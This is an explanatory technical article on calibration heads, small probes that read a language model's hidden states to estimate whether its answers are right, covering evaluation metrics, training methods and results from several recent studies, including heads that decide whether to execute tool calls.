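# Calibration heads for language models: estimating confidence from internal features without training on the model's stated confidence

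## Confidence, accuracy and the signals a language model gives

A calibration head is a small learned module that uses a language model's internal features to estimate the probability that the model's answer is right. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so people who rely on them need an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. When a model is asked for its confidence, the number it gives is often far too high, so researchers have looked for a better estimate in the intermediate calculations that lead to the answer.

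Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The model hedged in its reasoning, then answered York with a confidence of 85 out of 100. The correct answer is Glasgow. A calibration head that read the model's internal features just before the answer gave York a confidence of 0.665.

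That is still too high for a wrong answer, and a head will not catch every mistake. But its estimates can match the model's accuracy over many answers. If a good head gives 0.665 to several hundred answers, about two thirds of them should be right, whereas answers that the model marks 85 may be right much less than 85% of the time. Across four sets of factual questions and two model families, Xi and colleagues found the head's average discrepancy 5 to 38 times smaller than that of the stated number.

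### Hidden states, layers and token positions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer updates each token's vector, using that vector and those of the tokens before it. The vector that stands at one token after one layer is a hidden state. The two small models that Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied have 28 and 36 layers, so a text of 200 tokens yields 7,200 hidden states in the deeper one. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the latest token into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

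$$P(\text{token } k)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software picks the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the process again.

A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the information a head can use depends on which token it reads. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun its answer. Xi and colleagues read it at the last token before the answer, after the model had written out its reasoning. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, recorded hidden states at every layer, both at the end of the prompt and at the end of the answer. None of these readings alters the model, so an operator can add a head to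 a finished system without changing its answers.

### Measuring a confidence score

Let $p_i$ be the confidence score for answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence scores have good calibration if, among all the answers with score $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. They have good discrimination if right answers tend to have higher scores than wrong ones. Xi and colleagues cite a comparison of 80 models in which calibration and discrimination were almost uncorrelated.

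The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $n$ answers into $B$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence $\bar p_b$ and accuracy $\bar y_b$ in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\right|$$

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, also report a signed gap, the plain average of $p_i-y_i$, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence.

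For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In spite of the name it needs no curve. Compare each of the $n_+$ right answers with each of the $n_-$ wrong ones, and count a win when the right answer has the higher score and half a win for a tie:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\right)$$

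Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score, finally, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Suppose an answer is right with probability $q$ and the reported confidence is $p$. The expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, which equals $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. The second term does not depend on $p$, and the first is zero only at $p=q$, so overstating or understating confidence increases the expected penalty.

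The measures can give very different results for the same answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers and six are right. Scorer A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, while scorer B gives the six right answers 0.99 and the four wrong ones 0.90.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Scorer B | 0.354 | 1 | 0.324 |

B's ECE is calculated with all ten answers in one bin, where average confidence is 0.954 and accuracy is 0.6. A has an ECE of zero, but its scores do not help a reader who has time to check only four of the ten answers. B gives the four errors its lowest scores, so that reader would know which answers to check. But a reader who trusted B's scores would be 90% confident in each wrong answer, and AUROC does not measure this problem. B's AUROC would still be 1 if it had given 0.02 to the right answers and 0.01 to the wrong ones.

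The Brier score combines both faults in one number, and here A has the better score. Ghosh and colleagues separate the parts with a decomposition from weather forecasting, in which the Brier score equals reliability (squared calibration error) minus resolution (how far the accuracy of each group of answers departs from the overall accuracy) plus the constant $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy of the whole set. For A the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. For B, with each of its two confidence values as a group, it is 0.324 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.324. B has all the resolution that these ten answers allow, but its calibration error outweighs it.

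A score can have a low ECE and still separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on 842 questions that Qwen2.5 models had answered, 28% of them correctly. Stated confidence, after a calibration step, had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among repeated answers. But it had half the resolution of agreement and a worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.147, because it stayed near the overall accuracy. ECE also depends on the bins. For a probe on the hidden states, it fell from 0.050 to 0.034 when they used 10 bins instead of 15, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

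The constant $a(1-a)$ also makes Brier scores hard to compare across question sets. Random guessing on four-option questions, with a confidence of 0.25 each time, scores 0.1875. Qwen3-14B got only 6.6% of answers right on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions that Xi and colleagues used. A scorer that gave 0.066 every time on that set would score about 0.06 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A score can also get a high AUROC on a mixed set of questions just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Xi and colleagues therefore also compute AUROC within questions, comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, as does *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026).

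Scorer B is easy to repair by mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.90 to 0. Rescaling methods learn such a map from a separate set of graded answers. Temperature scaling divides the logits by one constant, and a constant above 1 makes confidence less extreme. Platt scaling passes a score $s$ through the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$, with fitted constants $a$ and $b$, and isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function. Applied to a single score, none of these methods can move a lower value above a higher one, provided $a$ is positive, so AUROC changes only through ties that isotonic regression creates. Much apparent miscalibration is only a matter of scale. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), the average ECE of one sampling-based score for GPT-4o was 0.672 raw, 0.434 after temperature scaling and 0.050 after isotonic regression. However, a map fitted on one dataset may not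 work on others. Xi and colleagues fitted an isotonic map to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA and cut its ECE there from 0.178 to 0.013, but with the same map the average ECE on three other question sets was 0.274.

### Five sources of a confidence number

The number $p_i$ can come from five sources, which differ considerably in how accessible they are to outsiders and how much compute they need per answer.

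| Source | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens, or a short second request |
| True/False judgment | Token probabilities | One short extra pass |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several more full answers, plus matching them |
| Learned head | Hidden states, and graded answers for training | Almost none once trained |

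Token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the answer it wrote. In a multiple-choice test this is the probability of the letter, and in free text it is an average over the answer's tokens. Commercial providers often withhold it. It also depends on the wording as much as on the fact. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" compete for probability although both are right. Evidence on its usefulness conflicts. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the entropy of token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence does. Xi and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.636 for answer probability and 0.825 for stated confidence. The written reasoning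 may explain this, because once the model has named York in its reasoning, it is almost certain to write "York" in the answer line.

Stated confidence works with any model that produces text, which is its main advantage. Zhao and colleagues first get an answer and then ask for an integer from 0 to 99, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues request the answer and probability together. Models sometimes give no usable number; on one question set, Qwen3-14B gave one in only 72% of its responses. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models tend to round to the nearest 5%. Models' verbal phrases also don't mean what a human reader would take them to mean. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* fitted a probability to each phrase in GPT-4o's answers to science questions and got 0.355 for "very likely", which people place near 0.85. The fit also gives "likely" a probability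 of exactly zero, which suggests that some phrases had few examples, so the individual values deserve little weight.

A more serious problem is that a model's stated confidence depends on how the question is asked. Ghosh and colleagues requested confidence both as a percentage and as one of five labels, and the two barely correlated (0.13). They also offered the models a bet that gave one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one, and zero for a pass. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer whenever it is more than two-thirds sure. But the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated at least 90% confidence.

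Larger commercial models do better, but unevenly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 private questions to 15 of them, and five had a Brier score worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting the true chance of being right. Their finding that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated is weak, because the two models it compares, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, have the same Brier score to three decimals, 0.103.

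Kadavath and colleagues use P(True) to mean the probability a model gives the token "True" when shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true. They found that models have more trouble judging their own answers, which tend to seem plausible to them, and that showing a model several of its other attempts first improved the results. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026) also tested the effect of an answer's position in the conversation by placing identical answers in either the assistant's turn or the user's. Across six open-weight models, P(True) averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

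Agreement among samples can serve as a confidence estimate without asking the model to assess itself. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and the estimate is the share of answers that match. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the answers by meaning and computing how widely they spread over the groups. Ghosh and colleagues drew ten samples per question, which took about ten times as much computation as answering once. The method cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

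A learned head requires most of the work up front. Xi and colleagues trained theirs on graded answers to 10,000 trivia questions, after which each new estimate takes one weighted sum over a hidden state. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained a similar "value head" to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. These heads need access to hidden states, which a service that returns only text does not expose. Like sampling, a head can also be overconfident when the model repeats the same error. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option however Xi and colleagues shuffled the choices, their head still gave an average confidence of 0.67.

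### Why post-training can change confidence without changing answers

A model first learns to predict the next token of existing text. The logarithmic loss used at this stage is a proper scoring rule, and the token probabilities tend to come out well calibrated. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, and two of the methods used do not reward accurate confidence. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), favours responses that score highly on a reward model fitted to people's preferences. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which such reward models scored confident responses higher whether or not they were correct. Another method gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Xi and colleagues note that this rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and treats abstaining the same as an error.

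A model's confidence can change while its preferred answer stays the same, because the answer depends on which logit is largest and the confidence depends on how far that logit is above the rest. With two options, softmax gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.73 when the gap between the logits is 1, and 0.95 when the gap is 3.

Instruction tuning can raise a model's accuracy while making its calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 49% to 57%, while its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.38. The base models' token probabilities were well calibrated, with ECEs from 0.04 to 0.10, but the percentages they gave when asked for their confidence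 had ECEs from 0.17 to 0.52. Each tuned version's stated confidence was worse calibrated than its base model's.

If post-training mainly scales up the logits, scaling them back down should restore calibration, and Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature adjustment did this fairly well for their RLHF models. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, found that it helped much less with the open-weight model Llama-2-7b-Chat, lowering ECE on MMLU only from 0.298 to 0.270. They then trained a small head to read the last hidden state and set a separate temperature for each token, which lowered ECE to 0.125 and left accuracy unchanged at 47.4%. The loss used to train the head, which pushes the model's wrong predictions towards uniform probabilities, seems to account for more of this gain than the hidden states do, because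 the same head trained with an ordinary loss reached only 0.226.

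## How a calibration head is built and trained

Xie and colleagues' head corrects the model's own token probabilities. Most calibration heads bypass those probabilities and estimate directly whether the answer is right. The simplest is the linear probe, a logistic regression on hidden states from a model whose weights stay fixed. Building one takes eight steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers and divide them into training, validation and test questions.
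2. Let the model answer each question, once or several times.
3. Grade every answer as right (1) or wrong (0), since any grading error goes straight into what the head learns.
4. Run the model over each prompt and answer, and store the hidden state at a chosen token for every layer under consideration.
5. Fit one probe per layer on the training questions.
6. Choose the layer and the strength of regularisation on the validation questions.
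7. If the probabilities are still too high or too low there, rescale them, for example with temperature or Platt scaling.
8. Measure calibration and discrimination on the test questions.

Building and training a calibration head takes little hardware beyond what is needed to run the model. For a model with 36 layers and 4,000 numbers per hidden state, the saved hidden states for 10,000 answers take up about 3 GB.

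The answers in step 2 should come from the model itself, so that the head trains on the kind of text it will later score. Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding*, sampled four answers to each training question for this reason. *LUMOS* (2026) uses probes for a different purpose, to measure how much a model knows, and pairs one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, whether or not the model would have given the correct one. Half the training examples are therefore right by construction, so if the model is right only 20% of the time in practice, an answer that such a probe scores at 0.5 will be right about 20% of the time, other things being equal. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, chose questions so that neither right nor wrong answers exceeded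 65% of a set, which creates a milder version of this problem. The calibration errors in that study apply to the balanced sets, and a head trained on them would need rescaling for a model that is right 90% of the time.

### Fitting, choosing a layer and splitting by question

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state $h$, plus a constant $b$:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

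Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights:

$$L=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Each answer contributes to the gradient in proportion to $p_i-y_i$, so a wrong answer with a score of 0.9 contributes nine times as much as a wrong answer with a score of 0.1. At the minimum, the gradient with respect to the bias $b$ is zero, so $\sum_i(p_i-y_i)=0$ and the logistic probe's average confidence equals the accuracy on the training answers. No comparable constraint applies to the confidence a model states when asked.

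The guarantee doesn't hold on new questions, mainly because of overfitting. With 4,000 weights and 1,000 answers, some choice of weights will almost always separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. Without the penalty, the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, and the probabilities approach 0 and 1. The penalty prevents this, and the best value of its constant $\lambda$ depends on the data. Miao and Ungar tried a broad range and kept the value that did best on validation data. Their probes use ridge regression, which replaces cross-entropy with squared error and drops the sigmoid. Its predictions can therefore fall below 0 or above 1, but its target can as easily be a success rate as a 0 or 1. Miao and Ungar used the success rate over 50 sampled answers.

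*LUMOS* picks the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set, while Kale picks the one with the lowest validation ECE. ECE seems the riskier criterion because a probe can score well on it without separating right answers from wrong ones, as scorer A did.

Studies agree only in part on which layers work best. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, fitted a classifier at every layer of six models on MMLU. Performance was flat over roughly the first 40% of layers, climbed steadily until about 65%, and was flat again to the end. Kale found that calibration error was lowest around layers 16 to 24 and that calibration often worsened in the last layers, but tested only every eighth layer. The two studies also use different measures, so the last layers may still rank answers well while giving worse probabilities. A builder has to repeat the search for each new model,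 and Xi and colleagues list this per-model configuration as a limitation of their method.

If the model answers any question more than once, the split in step 1 has to be by question, with all answers to a question on the same side. Suppose the model answers one question ten times and gets nine right, and a random split puts eight of the answers in the training set and two in the test set. All ten hidden states contain information about the question. With thousands of weights, the probe can learn to recognise that question and give its answers a score of about 0.9. Its scores for the two test answers will look good, although it has learned nothing useful for other questions. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, had four attempts at almost all of 35,854 mathematics problems and kept all attempts at a problem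 on the same side of the split. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* makes fuller use of a small dataset by training several probes, each with a different share of the questions held out, and scoring every answer with a probe that was not trained on its question. Splitting by question can still put paraphrases of the same question on both sides. Subhnil and colleagues checked their problems against standard test sets for exact matches and acknowledge that this would miss paraphrases.

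### The P(IK) value head

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues built an early calibration head, which they called a "value head", and trained the whole language model along with it. The head outputs one extra logit beside the usual next-token scores and is trained to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. It reads the last token of the question, before the model generates an answer.

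For each trivia question, the researchers sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". The loss on that question is $-20\log p-10\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the head's predicted probability of "I know". It is smallest where $20/p=10/(1-p)$, at $p=2/3$, so the copies have the same effect as a single target equal to the success rate. A model can have a high success rate without knowing the answer. In an example the paper credits to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time if it picks at random. A confidence of 0.75 is right for such an answer, though the label "I know" overstates what the model knows.

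The head on the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on trivia questions that were not in its training data. It separated questions that the model usually got right from the others with an AUROC of 0.864. Its confidence also changed with the context in the prompt, although it was trained only on questions without context. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" its confidence was 18%, which rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. The head was often poorly calibrated on other kinds of task.

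Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model to state its confidence. They asked it "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and trained it to reply with a percentage from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10. They hoped that a few worked examples in the prompt would then help on new tasks. They saw no major gains and continued with the value head, but the experiments were early and they thought the approach was worth trying again, so this is only weak evidence against training stated confidence directly.

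### What the training may change

Training the whole model takes a lot of compute. It also makes the model that outputs P(IK) slightly different from the one that produced the sampled answers, so the operator must either keep two sets of weights or accept that the answers may change. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, tested methods that need less compute on Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

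The arrangement that needs the least compute trains a small neural network on the last-layer features of a frozen model. Another uses the same network but also adjusts the model through low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps each weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. At rank 8, the setting used in the experiments, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The last arrangement, LoRA + Prompt, has no separate network. A prompt asks the model whether the proposed answer is correct, and training adjusts the probabilities of the two tokens that stand for yes and no, much like a trained version of P(True).

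Kapoor and colleagues trained on about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 benchmarks, with 2,000 held out for temperature scaling. They tested on MMLU in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form, where the model must write the answer without seeing any options. Frozen features beat methods without training on multiple-choice questions but fell behind on open-ended ones. LoRA + Prompt trained only on multiple-choice questions did better on open-ended questions than a frozen probe trained on open-ended questions. They conclude from this that good performance requires training through the model's features.

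Adapting the features can harm calibration. A penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions reduced average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC hardly changed. Training on about 1,000 graded examples beat the simpler methods and worked almost as well as training on 20,000, and gains shrank after about 5,000.

Later results with frozen models suggest that adapting the model's features is not always necessary. ActCab, the head that Liu and colleagues built on Llama-2-7b, is a single linear layer that takes the last layer's hidden states, averaged over the answer's tokens. Its average ECE on five sets of open-ended questions was 0.054, compared with 0.462 for stated confidence and 0.089 for the best competing method. Xi and colleagues' frozen probe also far outperformed stated confidence on open factual questions. But Liu and colleagues fitted ActCab separately for each dataset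 and did not compare it with a LoRA-trained estimator. Their results therefore do not contradict Kapoor and colleagues' narrower finding that adapted features transfer better between question formats. For a single, known type of question, a frozen probe is the sensible first choice because it takes little compute and cannot change the model's answers.

Part of ActCab's low ECE comes from its training targets. Liu and colleagues argue that 0/1 labels push a classifier towards extreme scores. So they divide the training set into folds, score each answer with a classifier that did not train on its fold, sort the answers into ten bins by score, and replace each label with the accuracy of its bin. The final head trains on these softened labels, which in effect builds a rescaling step into the targets. This lowered average ECE from 0.080 to 0.054. The average Brier score improved only from 0.177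 to 0.172, which suggests that the softened labels did little to help the head separate right answers from wrong ones. ActCab's average Brier score is 0.027 better than the next-best method's, but about four fifths of that difference comes from one dataset, WikiQA, which has 293 test questions.

A head can also be trained alongside a model that is still changing. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) did this during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They cut each chain of reasoning at several points and forced the model to answer $K$ times from each cut. The share of right answers was the target for a two-layer network that reads the last layer's hidden state at the cut. The head keeps training as the model changes, because a head fitted to earlier hidden states may not suit later ones. The gradients of the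 head's loss stop at the head, so this loss does not directly train the model to make the head's task easier.

Blocked gradients alone would leave the model untouched by the head. In this method, however, the head's scores also enter the model's reward. The cut points fall into a group $B^+$, from which at least half of the forced answers were right, and a group $B^-$, with the rest. If $C_b$ is the head's confidence at cut $b$, the model receives, on top of its reward for a correct final answer, a multiple of

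$$R_{\text{margin}}=\frac{1}{|B^+|}\sum_{b\in B^+}C_b-\frac{1}{|B^-|}\sum_{b\in B^-}C_b$$

An empty group counts as zero. Reinforcement learning thus favours reasoning in which promising and unpromising stages receive clearly different scores, so the head does affect the model, through the reward. Wang and colleagues had tried using a Brier penalty to reward accurate confidence at each point, and found that this improved calibration but reduced accuracy.

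Across five sets of mathematics problems, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 54.3% to 62.1% but worsened calibration. A head trained alongside the model had an ECE of 0.130, compared with 0.101 for a head on the original model. With the margin reward, accuracy was 61.8% and ECE was 0.091, so the reward mostly reversed the increase in ECE that reinforcement learning had caused. On the AMC problems, however, ECE rose with the reward, from 0.045 to 0.070. The head itself seems to matter at least as much as the reward, since a model trained to state calibrated confidence in words had an ECE of 0.189, compared with 0.130 for the head trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

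### Reading before, after and during the solution

P(IK) is estimated before the model has worked on the question. A head applied later can also use the results of the model's reasoning, but the model must generate the answer first, which takes nearly all the computation. Subramani and colleagues timed one 30-billion-parameter model at 15.75 seconds per tool call, and their head at 0.00007 seconds. An early estimate can therefore save a lot of computation if the operator uses it to pass hard questions to a stronger model or a search engine.

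Kale compared the two positions in five open-weight models on factual, mathematical and logical questions. Each model estimated its chance of success, answered, and then estimated the probability that its answer was right. At both points, a linear probe read the hidden state at the last token of the request for confidence. The table gives the difference between the best probe and the stated confidence at each point.

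| Questions | ECE, before | AUROC, before | ECE, after | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | −0.18 | +0.11 | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Mathematical | −0.01 | +0.05 | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Logical | −0.20 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.15 |

The probe beat the stated number in every cell, though it barely improved calibration on mathematics problems the model had not yet solved. In most layers, probes that read after the answer also had lower ECE than those that read before it. This fits the tasks, since a model either has a fact or lacks it when the question ends, but it has not yet made any mistake in a long calculation. The hidden state at the end of a request for confidence may already contain the number the model is about to state, so this set-up calls for caution. For their accuracy probes, Miao and Ungar used what they call a pure correctness prompt.

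Kale also tried to get the benefit of waiting for the answer from an earlier hidden state. Kale first trained a probe that reads after the answer to predict correctness, then fitted a ridge regression on the earlier hidden state to reproduce that probe's scores $t_i$, by minimising $\sum_i(\hat c_i-t_i)^2$. The scores are a smoother target than 0/1 labels because they distinguish a narrow success from a safe one. According to Kale, this recovers much of the improvement in calibration and needs few training examples.

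Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, allow readings all the way along. Subhnil and colleagues divided each solution by Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters into steps of at least 400 tokens and stored hidden states from two layers at each step. Their head is a small transformer that runs over the sequence of steps and looks only backwards. At step $t$ it outputs

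$$c_t=\sigma(g(h_1,\dots,h_t))$$

where $g$ is the transformer. During training, every step of a solution carries the grade of the final answer. An early step in a solution that later fails thus gets the label 0 even if the step itself is faultless. This is less odd than it sounds. Many solutions that look alike at step 3 will end differently, and cross-entropy pushes the score at step 3 towards the share of them that succeed. What the head learns is the chance of success given the steps so far, and it does not learn whether the latest step is valid.

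On new problems, this head had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models and an ECE of 0.014 and 0.024, before any rescaling. A classifier that used only eleven features of the written text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, had an AUROC of 0.78 and 0.77. The head's lead is real but smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the threshold for useful information in the hidden states. Although the head was well calibrated on average, it still gave a final score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions that had been recoverable until some step ruined them. For about half of the solutions, the state stored for the final step mistakenly came from an earlier one, which may have reduced the head's accuracy.

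### The form of the head and of its output

For a single hidden state, the form of the head matters less than one might expect. Kale found that linear heads consistently did better than non-linear ones. Subramani and colleagues chose random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, but these were only slightly better than logistic regression in early trials. A transformer makes sense when the input is a sequence.

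A bigger choice is whether the head outputs a probability or a temperature. A temperature head uses the hidden state to compute the number that temperature scaling divides the logits by, which is ordinarily a constant. Xie and colleagues' version computes a temperature for each token, while Thermometer, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024, predicts one for a whole task. Neither version changes the token to which the model gives the highest probability.

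A temperature that varies between answers can change which answer has the higher confidence, which a single fixed temperature cannot do. Suppose two questions have two options each, and the logits differ by 2 on the first and by 1 on the second. Unscaled, the model's confidence is 0.88 on the first and 0.73 on the second. With a temperature of 4 for the first question and 1 for the second, it becomes 0.62 and 0.73. However high the temperature, though, the preferred one of four options keeps a probability of at least 0.25, even on trick questions where the model is right one time in ten. In free text, the probability is also still split among different wordings of the same correct answer. A head that outputs the probability of being right has neither limitation, which is probably why most recent designs take that form.

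### Heads that decide whether to trust an output

Some heads serve a decision. When a model acts as an agent it writes tool calls, which are commands that other software executes, and a wrong one can delete files or spend money. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, built a head to decide whether to execute such a call. Suppose a correct call is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$, and doing nothing is worth 0. Executing pays on average if $p-(1-p)c>0$, that is, if

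$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong call loses nine times what a correct one gains, the agent should act only when $p$, its estimated probability of being correct, is above 0.9. If a wrong call loses only a ninth of what a correct one gains, the threshold drops to 0.1. The rule works only if $p$ is calibrated, meaning that calls with $p$ near 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time.

MICE, short for model-internal confidence estimators, first converts the hidden states of each intermediate layer into text by applying the step that the model normally applies only after its last layer. Each layer yields a draft of the tool call, which is gibberish in the early layers and close to the final version in the late ones. A separate language model then measures how similar each draft is to the final call. A logistic regression or a random forest estimates confidence from these similarities and the probability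 of the call's tokens. The idea is that a call that took shape gradually over the second half of the layers deserves more trust than one that changed drastically at the end.

Training used 1,500 calls to 50 tools, and a call counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. With the threshold at 0.9, an agent that relied on the raw token probabilities of Llama3.2-3B would have lost an average of 1.528 units per request, while an agent that did nothing would have lost none. Recalibrating those probabilities removed most of that loss. MICE with a random forest added another 0.03 to 0.04 units per request, averaged over all thresholds, for the three models in the test. Its calibration error was no lower than that of the recalibrated probabilities, so the gain came from better distinguishing right calls from wrong ones.

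Comparing drafts with a second language model is slow. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), which follows the line of work from MICE to its successor ACUTE, lists removing that second model as a main change. ACUTE averages the hidden states over the output tokens at each layer. Its random forest takes the probability of the output tokens and one of three other inputs: the average at a single layer, the similarity of each layer's average to the last layer's, or 10 to 20 summary components from every layer.

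To judge such heads, Subramani and colleagues devised a measure called EURO, for expected utility renormalized by the oracle. For a threshold $u$, let $N_{tp}$ be the number of right answers with scores above it and $N_{tn}$ the number of wrong answers with scores at or below it. With $n_+$ right and $n_-$ wrong answers in all,

$$\text{EURO}(u)=\frac{(1-u)N_{tp}+u\,N_{tn}}{(1-u)\,n_++u\,n_-}$$

Consider again scorer A, which gave all ten answers 0.6, and scorer B, which gave the six right ones 0.99 and the four wrong ones 0.90. At a threshold of 0.5 both trust everything and get 0.6. At 0.95, B trusts exactly the right answers and gets 1. A trusts nothing, yet still gets 0.93, because at high thresholds the measure mostly rewards caution. Averaging over all thresholds gives AUC-EURO. If half of a model's answers are right, a scorer that always says 0.5 has an AUC-EURO of 0.75, so values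 in the high 0.70s may mean little. These are the averages over six models:

| Task | Raw token probability | Recalibrated token probability | Best ACUTE head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Tool calls | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Summaries of papers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The gain is large for tool calls and close to zero for summaries. A summary counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference summary, and the model's hidden states contain little information about the reference's wording.

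For tool calls with Gemma 3 12B, ACUTE heads that read hidden states or their summary components did better with 25 training examples than the recalibrated probabilities did with 1,000. The 25 is not comparable to Kapoor and colleagues' thousand. The recalibration methods have only one input, the token probability, and more data cannot add what that input lacks. The result is good evidence that hidden states contain information that the token probability lacks. It doesn't show that 25 examples are enough to train a head with trustworthy probabilities, and 25 graded calls would be far too few to check those probabilities.

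## Where the accuracy targets come from

A head learns to predict whatever its labels record. Subramani and colleagues, for example, graded summaries by overlap in wording, so a head trained on those grades learns to predict only that overlap. Before training, the builder therefore has to decide what a label of 1 means and then find out how often the labels are wrong.

### This answer or this question

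A label can record whether one answer is right or how often the model gets the question right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response calibration, where confidence matches the correctness of single answers, from capability calibration, where it matches the success rate. In this section, $C$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $p$ is the model's true success rate on a question, and $s$ is the head's output.

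Suppose we ask a model ten times which city was the 1990 City of Culture, and it answers Glasgow seven times and York three times. The response label is 1 for each Glasgow answer, which is correct, and 0 for each York answer. The success-rate label is 0.7 for all ten. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect response score equals $C$, the correctness of the individual answer, while a perfect capability score equals $p$, the model's probability of answering the question correctly.

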